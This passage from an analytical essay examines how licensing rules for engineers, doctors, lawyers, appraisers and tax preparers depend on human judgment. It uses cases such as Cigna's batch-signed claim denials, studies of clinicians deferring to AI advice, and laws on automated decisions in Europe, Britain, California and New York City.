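Professional Engineers and Geoscientists Newfoundland and Labrador (PEGNL), the regulator in that Canadian province, pays more attention to the tool. Under its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), engineers must test a tool on problems with known answers, see how its results respond to changed inputs, and look for conditions where it fails. PEGNL accepts that full testing may not be practical for most tools built on language models, because nobody can inspect their internal logic. Engineers then have to show that the supplier is reputable and the tool suits the task, and review the output more closely to make up for what they can't inspect.

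Engineers must verify AI-generated designs independently, using "traditional methods or professional judgment", and tell clients when AI materially influenced the work. PEGNL describes its guidelines as advice on what a reasonable and prudent engineer would do, but warns that failing to follow them could lead to discipline. An engineer facing discipline can't use the software's mistake as a defense.

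### Reviewing a floor beam after the fact

Suppose a developer is turning a warehouse into offices. The developer's staff give the floor plan to a generative tool, which designs a steel beam and produces drawings and calculations. A licensed engineer first sees the design when the staff send it to her to be sealed.

The beam spans 20 feet and supports a strip of floor 10 feet wide. The tool assumed that the floor itself weighs 60 pounds per square foot and that people and furniture add 50, so each foot of beam carries 1,100 pounds. For an evenly loaded beam resting on supports at both ends, the greatest bending moment, which measures how hard the load is trying to bend the beam, is the load per foot times the square of the span, divided by 8:

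1,100 × 20² / 8 = 55,000 foot-pounds

The tool chose a beam that can resist 92,000 foot-pounds, which leaves a comfortable margin. The engineer repeats the calculation and finds no mistake.

But the tenant plans to fill this room with shelves of paper files, which load the floor at 150 pounds per square foot instead of 50. Each foot of beam would then carry 2,100 pounds, and the bending moment would be 105,000 foot-pounds, more than the beam can resist. She could not have found this problem by checking the arithmetic, so she had to ask how the tenant would use the room.

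Whether she may seal the design if she only reviewed it depends on whose standard applies.

| Standard | Legal force | Is later review enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's statute on seals | Binding | Yes for designs by certain people; it doesn't mention designs by software |
| North Carolina's rule on seals, read with its AI guidelines | The rule is binding; the guidelines explain it | No, because she didn't supervise the work in progress |
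| PEGNL's guideline | Advice, but ignoring it can lead to discipline | Perhaps, if she verifies the design independently |
| Position Statement 6.10 | Advice | Unclear |
| NSPE's position | A professional society's opinion | No |

Utah is the most interesting case because its legislature accepts later review in some situations. Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, an engineer may seal plans that she or a supervised subordinate prepared. She may also seal plans by another licensed engineer or architect, even one from another state, or by a person exempt from licensing, if she performs a "thorough review" and makes any necessary corrections before submitting them.

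Letting an engineer seal another engineer's plans is easy to defend, because someone with a license has already made the decisions. Utah also lets engineers seal plans by people who are exempt from licensing, so it sometimes accepts a thorough review even when nobody with a license took part in the design.

Software fits none of these categories well. The engineer could say that she prepared the beam design herself with the tool's help, but that is hard to believe if she first saw it when it was finished. The tool isn't her employee or a "person" exempt from licensing. Yet if an exempt person had run the same tool and put his name on the plans, she could argue that he had prepared them and that her review was enough, even though the beam would be no safer.

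The paper files are a good argument for NSPE's stricter view. The most important judgment in this design, about how people would use the room, came before any calculation. An engineer who is there at the start is more likely to ask about that use. PEGNL points out that an engineer or someone acting for one made many of the assumptions and judgments built into older software. A language model may supply the 50-pound figure without anyone having chosen it for this building.

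But a thorough reviewer can ask the same question, and being involved from the start doesn't guarantee that an engineer will ask it. A reviewer who had no part in the design may notice a bad assumption sooner, since she has no reason to defend it. Early involvement is also easy to fake. An engineer could spend two minutes typing instructions for the tool, glance at a draft, and claim to have directed the work from conception to completion.

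For this beam, the engineer can satisfy nearly everyone with little extra work by finding out what the room is for, setting the loads and the span before running the tool, and checking the result by hand. The conflict becomes more serious if AI tools get so reliable that her early involvement adds little. A client might then get a safer building by paying for a second, independent check of the finished design, but under NSPE's definition that check could never justify a seal.

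### Judgment and danger in the 2026 motion

In 2026 an NCEES task force on structural engineering proposed adding "condition assessment and evaluation of structures" to the services listed in the Model Law's definition. This means deciding whether an existing structure is still sound, for example by working out how much corrosion has weakened a bridge. The task force also considered construction oversight, commissioning (checking that a building's systems work as intended) and inspections, but left them out because contractors and certified inspectors often do them without an engineering license.

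NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) includes the table behind this choice:

| Activity | Engineering judgment required | Risk to the public if done badly | Who typically does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing construction | Low | Moderate | Contractors, inspectors |
| Commissioning systems | Low | Low | Contractors, agencies |
| Routine inspections | Medium | Low to moderate | Certified inspectors |
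| Condition assessment and evaluation | High | High to severe | Licensed engineers |

The task force cited four disasters to support its proposal, including the 2021 collapse of the Champlain Towers South apartment building in Florida, which killed 98 people. The disasters show how much is at stake, but they are weaker evidence about who should assess old structures. The task force linked the 2007 Minneapolis bridge collapse to design flaws, and a footbridge that fell in Florida in 2018 was still under construction. The task force did not show that an unlicensed assessor was to blame for any of the four. All five of its members were licensed engineers, who have the same interest as doctors and nurses in describing their work as judgment.

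In the table, judgment and risk are both highest for condition assessment, so either seems to justify requiring a license. They match less well further up the table, where the task force rated construction oversight at least as risky as routine inspections, even though it takes less judgment.

AI could greatly widen the gap between how much judgment a job requires and how risky it is. Suppose the owners of an apartment building worry about cracks in the concrete floor of its garage. Today a technician might take photographs, radar scans and moisture readings, and an engineer would interpret them. If a program could work out how much steel has rusted away and whether the floor can still carry its load, the job might require little human judgment. The risk rating would stay at "high to severe", because a wrong answer could still bring down the garage.

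A legislature that followed the judgment column would then stop requiring a license for this work, while one that followed the risk column would keep the requirement. A better program changes how likely the work is to go wrong, which neither column measures. When only people did the work, the judgment column was a rough guide to that likelihood, since an untrained person is likely to get a hard judgment wrong. It is a much weaker guide for a program. To decide whether the garage still needs an engineer, a legislature would want to know how often the program and engineers each make dangerous mistakes, and whether the two together do better than either alone.

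The proposed wording would be harder to challenge than the reasoning behind it, because it names an activity, condition assessment, and doesn't mention judgment. But it would only add an example to a definition that still depends on what the work requires. The garage's owners could argue that a job a program can do alone no longer requires an engineer's education, although naming condition assessment explicitly would make that argument harder to win.

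The same task force also proposed a definition that relies much more on danger. A "significant structure" would be one that poses a substantial hazard to human life if it fails. Examples include buildings with emergency surgery facilities, schools and day-care buildings with more than 250 occupants, occupied buildings of four or more stories, and bridge spans longer than 300 feet. A hospital would stay on this list even if design software improved. States could use the definition to reserve some of these structures for specialist structural engineers.

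NCEES's board of directors endorsed the motion on condition assessment and put it on the consent agenda for the August 2026 meeting. Delegates approve that agenda in a single vote without debate, except for items that a member board asks to consider separately. According to NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025), boards pulled six motions from the previous year's consent agenda, and delegates amended and adopted all six. The 2026 motion therefore probably passed in some form, but in late November NCEES's page about the meeting listed only the election of a treasurer and no results for motions.

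Even if the motion passed, it would only instruct another committee to write the change into the Model Law, and each state would then have to decide whether to adopt it. The change may have little practical effect, since the task force found that most states already include "evaluation" in their definitions.

### Should the people who build the tools need a license?

NSPE also argues that anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees an AI system with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same licensing standards as a professional engineer. NSPE represents professional engineers, so it has an interest in the value of the license, but the proposal addresses a real gap. An engineer who can't inspect a tool currently has to rely heavily on the supplier's reputation. A license would give the tool's developers something to lose if they were careless.

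States would find it hard to decide which developers a licensing requirement should cover. Someone who builds a program for designing bridges clearly affects public safety. A general chatbot can also size a beam, although its developers may never have thought about beams. Many developers are employees working on their company's product, so states might have to narrow the industrial exemption before the requirement could apply to them.

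Licensed developers could make the tool more accurate and have it ask what each room is for before choosing a beam. But they would not be there to notice if the developer's staff answered "offices" without checking with the tenant.

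## How can a law tell real human judgment from a signature?

An engineer's seal on a design looks the same whether the engineer checked the design carefully or only glanced at it. Any rule that requires human judgment can have this problem of nominal judgment, where a person approves work without assessing it. The best-documented example comes from health insurance.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's doctors had signed the denial letter. She denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023.

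Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on a list of those that justify a given test. Former employees said that when it wasn't, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said. Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

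Cigna disputes this account. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and runs only after patients are treated. It also says that medical directors review the claims with mismatched codes, and that the software involves no algorithms or AI. Cigna (2025) repeated in a court filing that PxDx is not an "algorithm". Matching codes against a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but the company is right that it takes no AI. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before the reporting, so nominal judgment is much older than language models.

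Cigna's better argument is that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, also rejects claims with the wrong diagnosis code without offering a discussion with a doctor. If a code settles whether a test was necessary, a doctor's signature adds nothing. But the code did not settle van Terheyden's case. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have revealed one. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter at least referred to the patient's records, so even a law that guaranteed a real review would not ensure that the review was good.

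### What courts and regulators did

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also let some plaintiffs proceed under a California statute that allows only a physician or another competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, a restriction that SB 1120 later spelled out for AI. He reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

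As in *Lola*, the judge took the allegations as true and did not find that Cigna's doctors had behaved this way. Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx because they had no evidence to rebut a Cigna medical officer, who declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had no such letters on file. A patient who sees only a signed letter has little way to find out whether an algorithm handled the claim. Insurers in other cases have also denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*.

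By August 2026, Cigna had given the patients' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages in the lawsuit, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027, and a similar class action was under way in Connecticut.

Regulators had a chance to notice the problem before the news reports. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) reviewed 182 of the company's files and found four late denials and a few faulty letters, and the company paid an $8,500 fine. The report's only comment on PxDx was that one paragraph of its denial letters should be moved.

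After the reports, a congressional committee demanded documents, several state regulators said they would look more closely, and two accreditation bodies opened investigations, as ProPublica reported in May 2023. But routine examinations can still miss nominal judgment. The Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Examination Report of Cigna Health & Life Insurance Company* (2026), which concerned advance approvals and appeals rather than PxDx, tested whether decisions came on time, whether letters contained the required information, and whether qualified people decided appeals. The tests found violations, including that none of 152 denials of advance approval came with all the required information. But a qualified doctor who signed complete letters on time without reading the files would pass all these tests.

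### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A doctor who does read the file may still defer to the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that experience only partly protects radiologists from following wrong suggestions, but its figures don't predict how often they miss errors in practice, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

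Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, gave 44 physicians who had taken a course on AI six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An experiment with 223 health professionals, summarized in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below its level without AI, which suggests that bad advice is worse.

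In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors catch more errors when the software shows its sources. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

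With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But the citations made CORA's mistakes more persuasive. When physicians had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so those 23 questions may have been harder in other ways. Still, the physicians reviewed the basis for a recommendation, roughly as the FDA's exemption expects doctors to do, and that review sometimes misled them. Visual explanations may not help much either. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), such explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased AI advice.

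Other studies are more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but only 12 readings got worse because a pathologist adopted the wrong output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where specialists' notes looked much the same whether or not their patients had used the chatbot first. This suggests that the specialists weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, although they may have ignored them altogether.

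The results vary so much that a legislature can't assume a qualified reviewer will catch most errors or miss most of them. How many she catches depends on the task, how often the software is wrong, and how convincing its mistakes are.

### Does the skill to judge survive?

A reviewer also has to remain able to do the work herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to point out possible growths during the examination. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

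The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. It also covers only one visual task, so it can't show whether lawyers or auditors would lose their skills in the same way. But if the effect is real, it undermines rules that rely on human review, because using the software makes reviewers worse at noticing what it missed. Having reviewers do some cases without AI would be a partial remedy, and would also reveal whether their skills were slipping.

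### European rights against automated decisions

When a rule covers only decisions that no human made, a company can avoid it by adding a person to the process, and it spends the least if that person just clicks to approve each decision without reviewing it.

Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities stated that a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve automated refusals without reading them, even though the word "solely", read literally, would allow it.

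The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, which predicted how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would have a gap in their legal protection, because the lender often can't explain the score and SCHUFA, which can, would not have to.

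This test depends on what determined the result, regardless of who signed the letter. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. But a high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that nobody thought about the applications. Suppose a loan officer studies 100 low-scoring applications and agrees with the score in 97. She may have found that the score was nearly always right. The more accurate the score is, the harder it is to distinguish her decisions from those of a colleague who followed the score without opening the files.

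### The British and Californian tests

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The act also allows many more automated decisions, as long as people can contest them and have a human intervene. It keeps the tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records.

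The word "meaningful" clearly rules out a 1.2-second click, but it is less clear whether it rules out a review in which someone spends two minutes reading only the software's summary.

California's privacy agency completed more detailed regulations in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. Human involvement exempts a decision only if the person knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

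By analogy, the doctors in the Cigna case would fail the test because they allegedly did not analyze anything, although they presumably knew what a code mismatch meant and could have approved a claim. A company can prove its reviewers' authority with a job description and their knowledge with training records. It is harder to prove that they did any analysis, and the same is true of an auditor who approves a memo written by a model.

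The test also doesn't measure how well the person judges. The dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers because of a misleading citation would probably satisfy all three conditions, since they had read the output, weighed the sources and been free to disagree.

### New York City's missing audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers can avoid a rule of this kind without adding a human reviewer. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to choose among job candidates have had to get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

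Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50 résumés. If the employer says that her reading counts as much as the score, it can conclude that the law doesn't apply, even though no human considered the other 950 applicants. A regulator could object that the score alone eliminated them, but first it would have to learn that the employer uses the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a published audit had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use the kind of hiring tool it covers, and others may have decided that their recruiters have enough say to put their tools outside it. The law lets employers make that decision themselves and doesn't require them to disclose it, so outsiders can't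 tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### What a regulator could measure

The simplest measure is time per case. Cigna already kept monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor handled, and the Connecticut examiners could have learned more from those than from 182 files. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time can prove that there was no review.

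Longer times prove much less, because a reviewer can leave a file open while she answers email. An expert may also need only a few seconds for a simple case. Averages can mislead too. A doctor who studied one file for an hour and signed 2,999 others unread would average the same 1.2 seconds per file as one who glanced at all 3,000.

Regulators could also count how often reviewers override the software. A rate of zero over thousands of cases looks suspicious, but the right rate depends on how often the software is wrong. In the lung pathology trial, it was wrong in about 2.3% of readings, so a perfect reviewer would have disagreed about 23 times in 1,000. A reviewer who overruled the software in 23 random cases would have the same override rate but would mostly be wrong. Good reviewers should override software less often as it improves, so a falling rate could mean either that the software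 is better or that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A minimum rate would give companies a reason to reject sound results.

Successful appeals are better evidence of mistakes, but they cover only the denials that patients appeal. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. In its Medicare plans, patients appealed about one in five denials of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals, according to the committee chair's letter that ProPublica quoted. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong denials overall may be much lower than 80%. Regulators could get a fairer estimate by having independent doctors review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody contested.

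A regulator or an employer can test a reviewer most directly by slipping cases with known mistakes into her normal work, counting how many she catches, and withdrawing the cases before they affect anyone. The test should also include correct results, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake. Regulators would then need to measure both how often she catches mistakes and how often she accepts correct results. In the dermatology study, physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted CORA's correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who had started with the right answer resisted its wrong advice 64.6% of the time.

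A small test gives only a rough estimate of how well one person catches errors. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The result also depends on which errors are planted. A reviewer may easily spot a drug dose that is ten times too high and still accept a wrong diagnosis with a plausible citation, so a company that plants only crude mistakes will get results that overstate its reviewers' ability.

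Planted errors also require someone to know the right answer in advance, which is possible for a drug dose or a mismatched invoice. The right answer is much harder to know for an auditor's estimate of unpaid debts or a lawyer's advice on whether to accept a settlement, because careful experts may disagree and the planted "error" may be a reasonable view. For such work, a regulator would have to ask the reviewer to explain her reasons in person, without the software, and have another expert question her about them.

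## Do these definitions become incoherent, or deregulate, as AI improves?

Even if regulators can tell whether someone reviewed the work or only signed it, they still need a rule that covers the work. Some critics argue that rules based on human judgment will cover less and less work as AI improves. Others argue that these rules stop making sense once software and people produce the same results. These objections are separate, because a rule's clarity doesn't determine how much work it covers.

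### The deregulation argument in steps

Simon and colleagues built a version of the deregulation argument on *Lola*. It has the same form for any licensed work:

1. A rule covers work only if the work requires human judgment.
2. Work that a machine can do does not require human judgment.
3. Machines can do more each year.
4. The work remains as risky for the public as before.

If all four claims are true, the rule covers less each year while the risk stays the same. Machines can clearly do more each year, so the argument depends on the other three claims.

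Only some rules cover work because it requires human judgment. Washington's definition of law practice does, and the engineers' Model Law is similar. Rules that list acts or activities, like New York's for medicine and England's for legal services, don't cover less work when AI makes human judgment unnecessary.

Some laws cover more when software replaces people. The FDA's rule makes human judgment a condition for exemption, and Europe's restriction on automated decisions applies when human judgment is absent.

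An auditor's duty to exercise judgment doesn't shrink either, because it comes with issuing the opinion, whether or not the testing needs a human.

But such duties bind only license holders, and clients often need a license holder only because another rule reserves the work. If advice on leases stopped counting as law practice, a lawyer would still owe independent judgment to anyone who hired her, but her clients could go to a company that owed them no such duty. The deregulation argument therefore doesn't hold for the duties themselves, but shrinking the reserved work can reduce how much work they govern. This is less of a problem in auditing, where the law reserves the signed opinion itself.

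The claim about risk also needs correcting, because risk falls if a program makes fewer serious mistakes than licensed people do, and some deregulation might then do no harm. But under this argument, a rule stops applying as soon as a machine can do the work, even if nobody has shown that the machine does it well.

### Three readings of "requires judgment"

"Requires judgment" may describe the task, the person doing it, or the state of technology, so work a machine can do may still require human judgment under some readings. Suppose the bakery owner pays for advice on her lease. The table shows whether that advice counts as the practice of law under each reading.

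| What "requires judgment" describes | An unlicensed consultant reads the lease and gives advice | A program gives the advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Yes | Yes |
| The person doing the work | Yes, if she uses judgment | No |
| The state of technology | Only until a program can do the task | No |

If the phrase describes the task, advising on the lease requires judgment because no fixed procedure gives the answer. Suppose one clause lets the landlord move the bakery to another unit. Whether the owner should accept it depends on how much of her trade comes from people walking past and how likely the landlord is to use the clause. A program that advises her well has done a task that requires judgment, so the deregulation argument fails on this reading.

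A fixed procedure matters here only if it determines which answer is right, so that a client or regulator can check the work against it. Flipping a coin is a fixed procedure that doesn't do this. A trained model is arguably a fixed procedure too, since it turns inputs into answers by arithmetic, but nobody can check whether advice on a lease is right by looking at the model's numbers.

Sometimes people do work out a procedure that others can check, such as one for calculating how much notice a tenant must give. The task then stops requiring judgment from people too, as Abbott's theory would predict. The licensing rule then covers less work, but a license is also less necessary because clients can check the result.

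If the phrase describes the person doing the work, the rule stops covering the work once no person exercises judgment in doing it. The rule therefore covers less work as companies adopt software, even if the software is bad and doesn't improve. Courts can prevent this by treating the program's choices as the seller's conduct, as the judges did in *Reynoso*.

The argument works exactly as stated only if the phrase refers to what technology can do at the time, which is the hardest reading to accept. The consultant's legal position would change on the day a capable model came out, even though her work had not changed, as with the contract lawyer who reviews privileged emails. Courts would also have to decide how well a program must perform before it "can do" a task.

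The deregulation argument therefore threatens threshold rules mainly where judges look for a person who exercised judgment and don't attribute the program's choices to its seller.

### Software that gave more than "mechanical assistance"

The US tax agency had to interpret similar wording in 1985. Federal law makes paid tax return preparers liable to penalties for some errors, but it exempted people who only provided "typing, reproducing, or other mechanical assistance". Software might seem to provide only mechanical assistance.

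In *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985), the IRS considered a company that sold a program for completing 1983 tax returns. The program explained what counted as income and who counted as a dependent. Customers used it without help from anyone at the company. They typed in their figures, and the program worked out which deductions and credits they could claim.

The company had forgotten to update the program after Congress changed the law in 1982. Taxpayers who claimed a certain investment credit now had to subtract half the credit from the cost of the property before calculating their yearly deductions. For a $10,000 machine with a $1,000 credit, the program would have calculated deductions from $10,000 instead of $9,500. The customer in the ruling therefore paid too little tax.

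The IRS held that the company was a return preparer because its program had made "substantive determinations" about how the law applied to the customer's facts, which was more than mechanical assistance. It did not matter whether employees had reviewed the return or entered any of the figures. The IRS used "mechanical" to describe the task rather than who or what performed it, so software could provide more than mechanical assistance.

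A company can be a tax return preparer even if none of its employees ever saw the return, but a person who uses some judgment can fall outside the definition. In an example from a tax regulation reproduced by Tax Notes, an employee types clients' information into tax software and has to use judgment to choose the right data fields. She isn't a return preparer because she exercises no "discretion or independent judgment" about the clients' tax positions.

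The ruling is one agency's interpretation, not a court's. It was also easier to reach than a similar ruling about law practice would be, because a company that counts as a tax preparer can stay in business. The IRS also excused this company from penalties for failing to perform duties such as giving the customer a copy of his return, since the company had played no part in completing the return.

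### A house price that is not an appraisal

Home valuation comes closest to a real example of the deregulation argument. To value a house before lending money on it, a bank can hire a licensed appraiser or use an automated valuation model, a program that estimates the price from data.

The Appraisal Standards Board, which writes the standards for American appraisers, said in its *USPAP Q&A* (2007) that a model's estimate is not an appraisal. It defined an appraisal as an opinion of value and reasoned that "only individuals can exercise judgment and form opinions". Under that definition, no model can produce an appraisal, however accurate it becomes. The board cautioned that jurisdictions with other definitions might disagree. Its *Advisory Opinion 18*, which already listed neural networks and AI as possible methods, allowed appraisers to use a model's output as a basis for their own opinions.

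Lenders can now skip the appraisal on some loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and package them for investors, may use their own models to check a home's contract price. If the price and the rest of the loan are acceptable, they offer to waive the appraisal. If the lender accepts, the appraisal standards don't apply because there is no appraisal.

Congress ordered a remedy in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Six federal agencies wrote the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Mortgage lenders and the companies that package mortgages must have policies to ensure a high level of confidence in their models' estimates. The policies must also protect against manipulated data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, require random testing, and comply with laws against discrimination. The rule took effect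 on October 1, 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

Improving a model doesn't take it outside this rule, which applies to any computerized model that lenders use for this purpose. The rule exempts models that licensed appraisers use in their appraisals, because an appraiser must reach a value she can support independently. The exemption therefore depends on human judgment, and a lender that replaces the appraiser with its own model comes under the rule.

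The remedy was slow and fairly light. The rule took effect fifteen years after the act, though bank regulators had published guidance on these models since 2010. It sets no minimum accuracy and lets each lender design its own controls. It doesn't bind the companies that build the models, although some commenters on the proposal pointed out that lenders can't control how the models are made.

Still, the rule shows that automation doesn't have to end in deregulation. *Four Futures of Legal Automation* (Pasquale and Cashwell, Balkinization, 2015) makes this point about lawyers. It argues that technology's effect on legal practice "can be checked or channeled by law itself", and describes four possible futures based on how far automation goes and how much society regulates. The deregulation argument treats one of these as inevitable, the "vestigial legal profession", in which automation is high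 and regulation is low.

### Are the definitions incoherent?

One argument that these definitions are incoherent is that definitions of law practice like Washington's are circular. This used to matter less because judges could rely on custom. To decide whether drafting wills was law practice, a judge could look at who usually drafted them. Custom is less helpful when a chatbot drafts a will, points out a tax problem and suggests what to write to an angry brother, all in one conversation.

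Critics also point to differences between states. Thomson Reuters quotes Stacey Marz, the administrative director of Alaska's court system, who said that "there is no uniform definition of the practice of law". This is costly for a company that wants to sell one product nationwide, but it doesn't make any single state's definition incoherent. In a LawNext column (2026), Ken Crutchfield asks whether the rules "can be applied consistently in practice" as technology and consumer behavior move away from what the drafters had in mind. That is a better criticism, but it shows vagueness rather than incoherence, and courts apply vague words like "reasonable" all the time.

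A more serious objection is that the law treats identical results differently depending on who produced them. An appraiser and a model may both value a house at $400,000, but only the appraiser's figure is an appraisal. This can be defensible. Someone who drives perfectly without a license still breaks the law, because licensing lets the state test drivers before they hurt anyone. Similarly, an appraiser can explain her figure and may lose her license if she made it up. Treating the results differently is harder to defend when it doesn't benefit the public.

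That happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a decision of the Federal Court of Australia. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked it to waive the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, discussed the debt with him by phone, then typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter by mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

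All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt, but Pintarich lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The tax office had therefore made no decision to waive it.

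If Celantano had considered the request and agreed to it, the same letter would have expressed a valid decision. Neither Pintarich nor his bank could have told the difference. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He compared Celantano to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. That officer has still made a decision, even if it isn't the one he intended. Kerr would have asked whether the agency was following its normal practices and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind each decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and he doubted that such cases would stay rare.

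Kerr's test seems better, because under the majority's test a citizen's rights depend on something only the agency can know. The majority fairly pointed out that the statute allows a waiver only if the tax office is satisfied about certain matters, which Celantano had not considered. But the tax office could have argued that it had made an invalid decision and chose not to.

The case involved a form letter, not AI, and the majority conceded that its account of a decision might not fit every legal issue. Australia's parliament can also avoid the problem by statute, as it did in the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

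### What other law still covers

Judges can read these definitions less literally by asking what a licensing law is for. If it is meant to protect people who can't check the advice they get, it should make little difference whether that advice came from a person or a program. The IRS interpreted the word "mechanical" in a similar way. But most states make unauthorized practice of law a crime, and American courts traditionally resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

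Other laws can also still apply to work that no longer falls under a licensing definition. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2025) argues that consumer protection and product liability laws already provide strong safeguards against harm from AI. Her article was published by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, but she is right that these laws don't depend on who holds a license. Someone harmed by careless design may also be able to sue for negligence.

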